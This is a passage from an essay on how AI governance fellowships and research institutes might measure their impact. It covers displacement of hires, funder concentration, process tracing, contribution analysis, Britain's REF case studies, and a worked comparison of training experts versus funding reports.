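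Five years of data would also change the cost estimate. Suppose the invented programme's lead over the finalists is 12 people in the first year, then 10, 8, 6 and 4, as some fellows leave the field and some finalists enter it. Over five years, the programme has added 40 years of work at $150,000 each, or $300,000 each if displacement halves the work added. A funder can compare that with the cost of paying someone's salary directly. If the lead had vanished after the first year, the programme would have added only 12 years of work, at $500,000 each before displacement.

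Programmes could also ask every finalist, before announcing the results, what they would do if rejected. ERA publishes a testimonial from a 2023 fellow who thought it "highly likely" they would not be in their current job without the fellowship. Fellows know more about their alternatives than outsiders do, but ERA chose which testimonials to publish, and people easily underestimate how well they would have done without help. If ERA had asked its finalists in advance, it could compare the rejected finalists' answers with what they went on to do.

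### Where fellows go, who pays and who gets in

GovAI's 2025 fellows have gone to Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as to think tanks and the UK AI Security Institute, and the 60% figure counts them all together. Donors who wanted to ease a shortage of experts in government may have paid to train staff for some of the richest companies in the world. Displacement is probably high in these jobs too, because a company with plenty of money and applicants would have filled the post anyway.

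GovAI, though, counts companies among the institutions it wants to help, and it advised several on their safety policies in 2025. A former fellow might also push harder for caution than whoever else would have had the job, but nobody has measured this, and the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that such a person may not keep the job. Programmes could at least publish separate figures for government, think tanks and companies, so that donors could decide which career moves to count.

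Several programmes also depend on the same few donors. GovAI lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as institutional funders for 2025, and Coefficient Giving has also supported Horizon. Two of the three have proposed projects for fellows on GovAI's applied track. A foundation can therefore pay for someone's training, suggest what they work on and later offer them a job or a grant. This may be hard to avoid in a small field, and GovAI is open about it. But it gives fellows a reason not to criticise the foundation, and a change in one donor's priorities could shrink several programmes at once. Horizon's political opponents have also based much of their attack on this dependence on a few donors.

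TechCongress has tried to avoid these problems. It takes no money from companies and lets no funder provide more than 20% of its budget. It also says that funders have no influence over which fellows it picks or where they work. Other programmes might struggle to copy this, because TechCongress takes no positions on policy, which probably makes it easier to find a wide range of donors.

Critics also suspect that the programmes recruit from a narrow circle. Horizon advertised its 2026 fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, but it has also recruited through the careers pages of public universities, including Binghamton and, for the 2027 cohort, Rutgers. It told Rutgers students that they needed no policy experience. The selection criteria probably matter more than where the programmes advertise. GovAI wants candidates for its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* to have a serious interest in using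 their careers to help with the transition to advanced AI, and ERA wants people who are committed to its mission. TechCongress, by contrast, avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas.

The programmes can fairly answer that three months of training would be wasted on someone with no interest in the subject. Their intake is also more varied than the critics suggest. Along with the Marine pilot, the 2026 IAPS cohort includes a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, a politician from Potsdam and a West Point philosopher.

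Even so, a narrow intake makes it harder for a programme to add anything. Applicants who have followed the field for years and already done one fellowship are the most likely to end up in AI governance without another. A programme that took more people from unrelated careers might add more people to the field, even though fewer of its alumni would stay and its published success rate would fall.

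## How should an AI governance research programme judge its own impact?

Following up rejected finalists can show whether a fellowship puts more people into AI policy, but not whether those people or the programme's reports changed any decisions. Each decision happens only once, so there is no comparison group. A programme can still collect much better evidence than most do if it starts before the decision.

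### Naming the decisions in advance

At the start of each year, a programme could list perhaps ten decisions it hopes to affect, with the likely date of each and the people who will make it. Suppose a technology ministry plans to require AI companies to report serious incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer system. An institute is writing a report on how the rule should work, and one of its former fellows has just joined the ministry. The institute would write on its list that the report should give the drafters a definition of a serious incident and deadlines they can copy. Because the fellow now answers to the ministry, the institute can list only what the training should have prepared the fellow to do, such as spot a definition that companies could easily evade.

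The institute should also write down what it expects the ministry to do without its help, because once the rule exists, the institute's staff will find it easy to believe that nobody else would have thought of it.

A list made in advance also makes failures harder to overlook. In *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations*, Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White (2025) reviewed 36 evaluations of lobbying and advocacy programmes that the Dutch government had supported with about €1.2 billion over five years. In the larger of the two funding schemes, 89% of the recorded outcomes were positive and 2% were negative. Sharma Waddington and colleagues see this as a sign of bias, because advocacy resembles venture capital, where most investments fail and a few earn large returns. Many of the evaluators had started from changes that programme staff reported, so they had little reason to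 look for failed attempts.

A programme with no successes in its first year may still be doing as well as it promised. If it has a 4% chance of changing each of ten decisions, there is a 66% chance that it will change none of them. Its funder would learn more from intermediate steps, such as whether policy drafters asked for the report and whether they used it.

### Keeping a dated record

The programme should record every request for advice and every briefing, and keep dated copies of its own drafts and of each official text. Dates are essential because a draft can't have influenced an official text written before it. Records are also more reliable than memory. In *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, Beach and Raimondo (2025) describe interviewing World Bank staff several years after they had advised a government. The staff could say whom they had met and how often, but not precisely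 what feedback they had received.

Requests for advice are useful early evidence because they show that officials at least want it. On Think Tanks reports how Guy Lodge judged the position of IPPR, a left-leaning British think tank, when he worked there. He took notice if the Conservative government went more than a week or two without asking for a briefing or an informal talk. He also watched whether the usual funders were turning down too many ideas and whether the progressive media had stopped covering IPPR's work. A request from a government with different politics is especially informative, since politicians tend to consult people who already agree with them.

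GovAI says that companies and government bodies asked for its input more often in 2025. These requests show only that there is demand for its advice. Each year, it could publish the number of requests, how many came from people who had never worked or studied at GovAI, and how many led to a change in a document.

### Testing a claim by process tracing

In the invented case, the institute publishes its report in March, proposing that companies should have 36 hours to report a break-in and ten days to report a failed attempt. In November the ministry publishes a rule with exactly those deadlines. The institute wants credit for the rule, and the former fellow may deserve some, but the ministry could also have found the deadlines elsewhere.

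Process tracing breaks a claim that a report influenced policy into steps. For example, a drafter read the report, copied its deadlines because they looked workable, and defended them when the ministry's lawyers objected. For each step, the evaluator asks who did what and why, and what evidence this would have left. In *Process Tracing*, Raimondo compares this to a detective looking for fingerprints. If the expected evidence is missing, the evaluator checks whether the records are complete and, if they are, revises the explanation.

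Some traces can only weaken a claim and others can only strengthen it. BetterEvaluation (2024) sorts them into four tests:

- **Hoop test:** If the report shaped the rule, the two must overlap somewhere. Overlap proves little, but a complete lack of it would sink the claim.
- **Smoking gun:** A drafter's email with the report's deadlines pasted into it would come close to proving the claim. Not finding one means little, because drafters don't write everything down.
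- **Straw in the wind:** Someone at the ministry downloaded the report in May. This fits the claim but proves nothing by itself.
- **Doubly decisive test:** A complete log of the drafters' sources would settle the question either way. Evaluators rarely get evidence this good.

The reasoning behind these tests is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a degree of confidence and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Suppose the evaluator initially sees a 20% chance that the report shaped the rule. A reporting deadline of some kind would be 95% likely if it did and 70% likely if it didn't, since other governments' rules have deadlines too. Looking for a deadline is a hoop test, because finding one raises the evaluator's confidence only to 25%, but finding none would cut it to 4%. The exact pair of deadlines might be 30% likely if the report shaped the rule and only 2% likely otherwise. Looking for the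 pair is much like a smoking-gun test, because finding it raises confidence from 20% to 79%, while not finding it lowers confidence only to 15%.

The numbers are guesses, and Beach and Raimondo advise evaluators to write "very probably" or "probably not" in their final reports unless they can estimate the likelihoods meaningfully. But to assign even rough numbers, an evaluator has to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, a step that success stories usually leave out.

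The table shows how different findings would bear on the invented rule.

| What the evaluator finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The June draft has no deadlines, the August draft has the report's two, and nobody else had proposed them | The report |
| A drafter who has never met the fellow emailed the deadlines to colleagues, with a link to the report | The report, without the fellow's help |
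| The fellow proposed the same deadlines in a ministry memo in February, before the institute had settled on any | The fellow |
| Minutes show that the finance ministry dropped its objection after the fellow explained how companies could comply | The fellow |
| The fellow gave the report to drafters who hadn't seen it | Both |
| The drafters' notes cite a foreign law with the same deadlines, passed in January | Neither |
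| The rule makes companies report incidents, as the minister had promised before the report or the fellow arrived | Neither, as far as having a rule is concerned |

The finance ministry's minutes show that the fellow won the argument, but they don't prove that the fellow changed the outcome, because another official might have won it too. The evaluator would need to find out whether anyone else in the ministry understood the subject well enough to do so, perhaps by looking at how colleagues had handled similar objections to other rules.

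#### A real case

The World Bank evaluation that Beach and Raimondo describe shows how much dated drafts can matter. The Bank had written a report on what was holding back an unnamed middle-income country, and similar ideas later appeared in the country's reform plan. At first, some evidence suggested that a domestic think tank had been more important than the Bank. The evaluators then compared successive drafts and found that many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's early documents but present in the Bank's early drafts and the think tank's later report. Bank staff had been meeting the think tank while both were writing.

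The country's head of state had also cited the Bank in an official speech. The evaluators had not expected this, because the country was sensitive about outside interference. They concluded that the Bank had very probably influenced the reforms in the way they described.

The evidence had gaps because the evaluators could not interview the national officials and the think tank sent only a short written reply. The evaluators also worked for the Bank's own evaluation office. The case is only partial evidence that reports have influence. Bank staff had spent a long time with officials during the drafting, learning which criticisms the government would refuse to hear, and those conversations were part of the reason the published text was persuasive.

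### Contribution analysis

Process tracing works best on a fairly narrow claim, such as where a deadline came from. Evaluators use contribution analysis to build the wider account that claim fits into. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, set out an early version in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001) for managers who had to report on results they only partly controlled.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes how to assess whether a programme contributed to a change. The evaluator decides what question to answer and how certain the answer has to be, then sets out how the programme was supposed to bring about the change and what else might have caused it. After gathering the existing evidence, the evaluator drafts an account of the programme's contribution and looks for weak points, partly by asking who disagrees with it. The evaluator then gathers new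 evidence on the weakest points, often through process tracing, and revises the account. Some of these steps may need repeating.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends explaining why a change happened before assessing the programme's part in it. In the invented case, the evaluator might find that the ministry acted because a model had broken into a hospital's servers and the minister had promised a response. The institute could then have contributed to the rule's deadlines and definition, but not to the decision to have a rule. An evaluator who started with the institute's report might easily have credited the institute with the whole rule.

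One evaluation applied the method to two forestry research centres in the Congo Basin. It set out five ways their research might have improved forest management, then drew on 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies. It found that the centres had contributed most to national management standards and to the criteria for certifying timber companies. These are technical documents that a count of new forestry laws would have missed.

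Contribution analysis can support the conclusion that a programme made a difference, but not an estimate of how large the difference was. Raimondo says much the same of process tracing. Neither method could confirm or refute a figure like Dafoe's 80%. Both take a lot of work, so a small programme might study two or three decisions a year. Choosing them at random from the original list would stop staff from picking the ones that went well.

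### Asking people with nothing to gain

Sharma Waddington and colleagues reviewed 36 evaluations and had high confidence in only two of them for their conclusions about what the programmes had achieved. They had medium confidence in 19 and low confidence in 15. Few evaluators had clearly consulted well-informed people outside the programmes, and few had tried to rule out other explanations. Interviewers often began by asking about the programme, which put it in people's minds before they had said what they thought caused the change.

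The invented institute could hire an outside interviewer to ask officials where the deadlines came from, and to mention the institute only at the end. Ideally the interviewer wouldn't know who was paying either. One of the Dutch evaluations kept the client's name from both the interviewers and the people they spoke to. Hiding the client won't always work in a small field, where an official may guess who commissioned the interview.

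Good people to interview include an official who has since left the ministry, someone in a department that opposed the rule, and a company lobbyist who argued for longer deadlines. The former fellow is also worth interviewing, but has an obvious interest in the answer, as does any official who hopes to work at the institute. Almost everyone has some stake, which can lead them to give the institute too little credit as well as too much. A senior official, for example, may prefer to remember the deadlines as the ministry's own idea. The interviewer therefore needs to check each account against the documents and count two colleagues who have already agreed on a story as one source.

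### What simple counts miss

Downloads and citations are much easier to collect than any of this. But in the invented case, the report could be downloaded 40,000 times without anyone in the ministry reading it, or only 200 times and still reach one reader there who copied the deadlines. Overton, which runs the database of policy documents, itself calls citations "one narrow measure of evidence use".

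Citation data can still reveal policy citations that researchers don't know about. Times Higher Education's *Policy influence of UK research ‘severely underestimated’* (2022) reports an analysis that compared Overton's citations with what British researchers had told their funder. Policy documents had cited work from hundreds more projects than the researchers' reports suggested. A programme could treat each citation as a lead and ask whoever wrote the policy document what difference the paper made.

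Counting only citations gives researchers reason to write general papers that think tanks will cite, and little reason to spend a month on a confidential draft clause that nobody will cite. Counting only placements encourages a programme to pick people who would have found jobs anyway and send them wherever jobs are plentiful. It also gives the same credit for a fellow who rewrites a national rule as for one whose office does no work on AI. It might lead a programme to cut the research that made its fellows worth hiring.

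GovAI's annual report lists publications, fellows' careers, events, and secondments to Britain's technology department and the OECD. It also records that GovAI gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, but not which provisions changed as a result. The companies may have wanted to keep that private.

A public decision would be a better test. If the US Department of Labor publishes its methods for measuring AI's effects on jobs, an evaluator could compare them with GovAI's earlier proposal and any from other groups.

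### Britain's impact case studies

Britain has used case studies to judge the wider effects of university research since 2014. *REF 2029 Town Hall* (Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski, 2026) says they form part of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps to allocate about £2 billion of funding a year. Engagement and impact will make up 25% of the score in the next round, according to Ulster University.

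REF 2029 (2025) sets a demanding counterfactual test, under which research counts only if the impact would not have happened, or would have been significantly smaller, without it. Each case study must explain how the research led to the change and list sources outside the university that can confirm it. AI governance programmes could usefully adopt all of these requirements.

The rules are less suitable for judging influence through people. Panels assess the impact of a department's research, not the impact of individuals, and a university can't claim research that someone did before joining it. If a professor becomes a government adviser, the department must show that the appointment or the advice drew on its research. This would capture some credentialing. But it would be hard to write a case study about a student who learned to think clearly about risk and became a good regulator ten years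 later.

The case studies are also weak evidence about typical research, because a department with 100 researchers submits only six and chooses its strongest. The department also picks the people who will confirm its claims, and the panels look at their evidence only in an audit.

*Impact Monoculture* (Bandola-Gill and Smith, 2021) found that case studies from 2014 followed four standard narratives, which were simpler than the ways research actually gains influence. Fast Track Impact replies that this kind of assessment is less of a problem than critics think, citing a comparison of high- and low-scoring case studies and noting that panels are supposed to reward differences in content, not storytelling. Both could be right, since a panel might score the stories fairly even if universities had left out the messier ones.

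An AI governance programme that wants to cover both changed decisions and greater capability could report them separately. NCCPE (2026), a British centre that promotes public engagement with research, lists different signs for different kinds of change. Revised guidance or a new policy document would be a sign of a changed decision, while new skills, roles or networks would be signs of greater capability. Capability is easy to neglect, and it made up only 6% of the outcomes that evaluators measured in the larger Dutch scheme, even though building it was one of the scheme's aims.

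The REF lets universities submit confidential case studies, which only assessors bound by a confidentiality agreement will read. An AI institute could also let an outside assessor read its private drafts and emails in confidence, then publish the assessor's conclusions. That would be better than asking donors to trust its own account, and might do less damage than having the drafts come out later, as RAND's did.

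### Training pays late

A programme that judges itself every year will tend to favour reports, because training takes longer to have an effect. Suppose a grant can pay for either a report or training. The report has a 4% chance of changing one decision this year and no effect after that. The training adds four experts to the field, each with a 0.5% chance a year of changing a similar decision, starting in year two.

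A funder who made 100 report grants could expect them to change four decisions, all in the first year. The same number of training grants would produce 400 experts, who together could be expected to change two decisions a year, starting in the second year. The training grants would not match the report grants' total until the end of the third year.

The table gives the expected number of decisions changed per 100 grants by the end of each year, now allowing for the possibility that some experts leave the field at the end of each working year.

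| End of year | Reports | Experts, none leave | Experts, a quarter leave each year | Experts, half leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 7.4 | Just under 4 |

If a quarter of the experts leave each year, their impact exceeds that of the reports during year four, but if half leave each year, it never quite equals that of the reports. Retention is therefore nearly as important as training, and a programme can measure it from its alumni records.

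The deadline matters as much. If governments will settle the important questions by the end of year two, the reports will change twice as many decisions as the experts, whose later work would come too late. A funder who doesn't know the deadline can average over the possibilities. If it is equally likely to be the end of year two or the end of year five, the reports will change four decisions on average, compared with five for the experts if none leave and 3.7 if a quarter leave each year.

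Some AI policy is being set now. GovAI expected much of its 2026 work on risk management to help companies comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. Problems this urgent and well defined meet Dafoe's own condition for favouring the written product. But a law leads to years of guidance, enforcement and amendments, so experts who arrive in year three can still influence some decisions. Training people who already hold relevant posts would also shorten the wait. If the four experts could start influencing decisions in the first year, they would draw level at the end of year two.

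The example probably favours training in one respect, because it treats four added experts as costing the same as one report. At $500,000 for each added person, as in the invented fellowship, the experts would cost $2 million, enough for five reports if each cost $400,000. If those reports addressed five different decisions, they would change 20 decisions per 100 grants, and the experts would need until the end of year eleven to match that, even if none of them left. But writing a report also trains its author, and the example doesn't count that benefit.

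### When analysis becomes cheap

AI could change this calculation by making reports cheaper to write. GovAI researchers helped run a randomised trial in which AI tools raised productivity in legal work by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested, and those tools are now at least a year old. If AI doubled the number of policy reports that a grant could buy, 100 grants would change eight decisions on average, as long as each report still had a 4% chance of changing one. The experts would then need until the end of year five to match that number.

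Each report's 4% chance would probably fall, though, because lobbyists and rival institutes can use the same tools, while officials have no more time to read. If twice as many reports competed for the same attention and each one's chance fell by half, the grants would again change four decisions. Officials might also rely more on names they trust, as the Canadian analysts in Doberstein's study did when they had only a summary. That would help established experts and institutions, and make it harder for an unknown institute to influence anyone by publishing. But officials could also use AI to check a report's reasoning, which would make the author's name less important.

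AI also makes influence harder to trace. An official may get an idea from an AI system's answer without learning which report it came from, so the report gains no download or citation. Matching wording also becomes weaker evidence, because the institute and the ministry might each have got the reporting deadlines of 36 hours and ten days by asking an AI system. An evaluator would have to ask the drafters how they used AI and whether they kept the answers.
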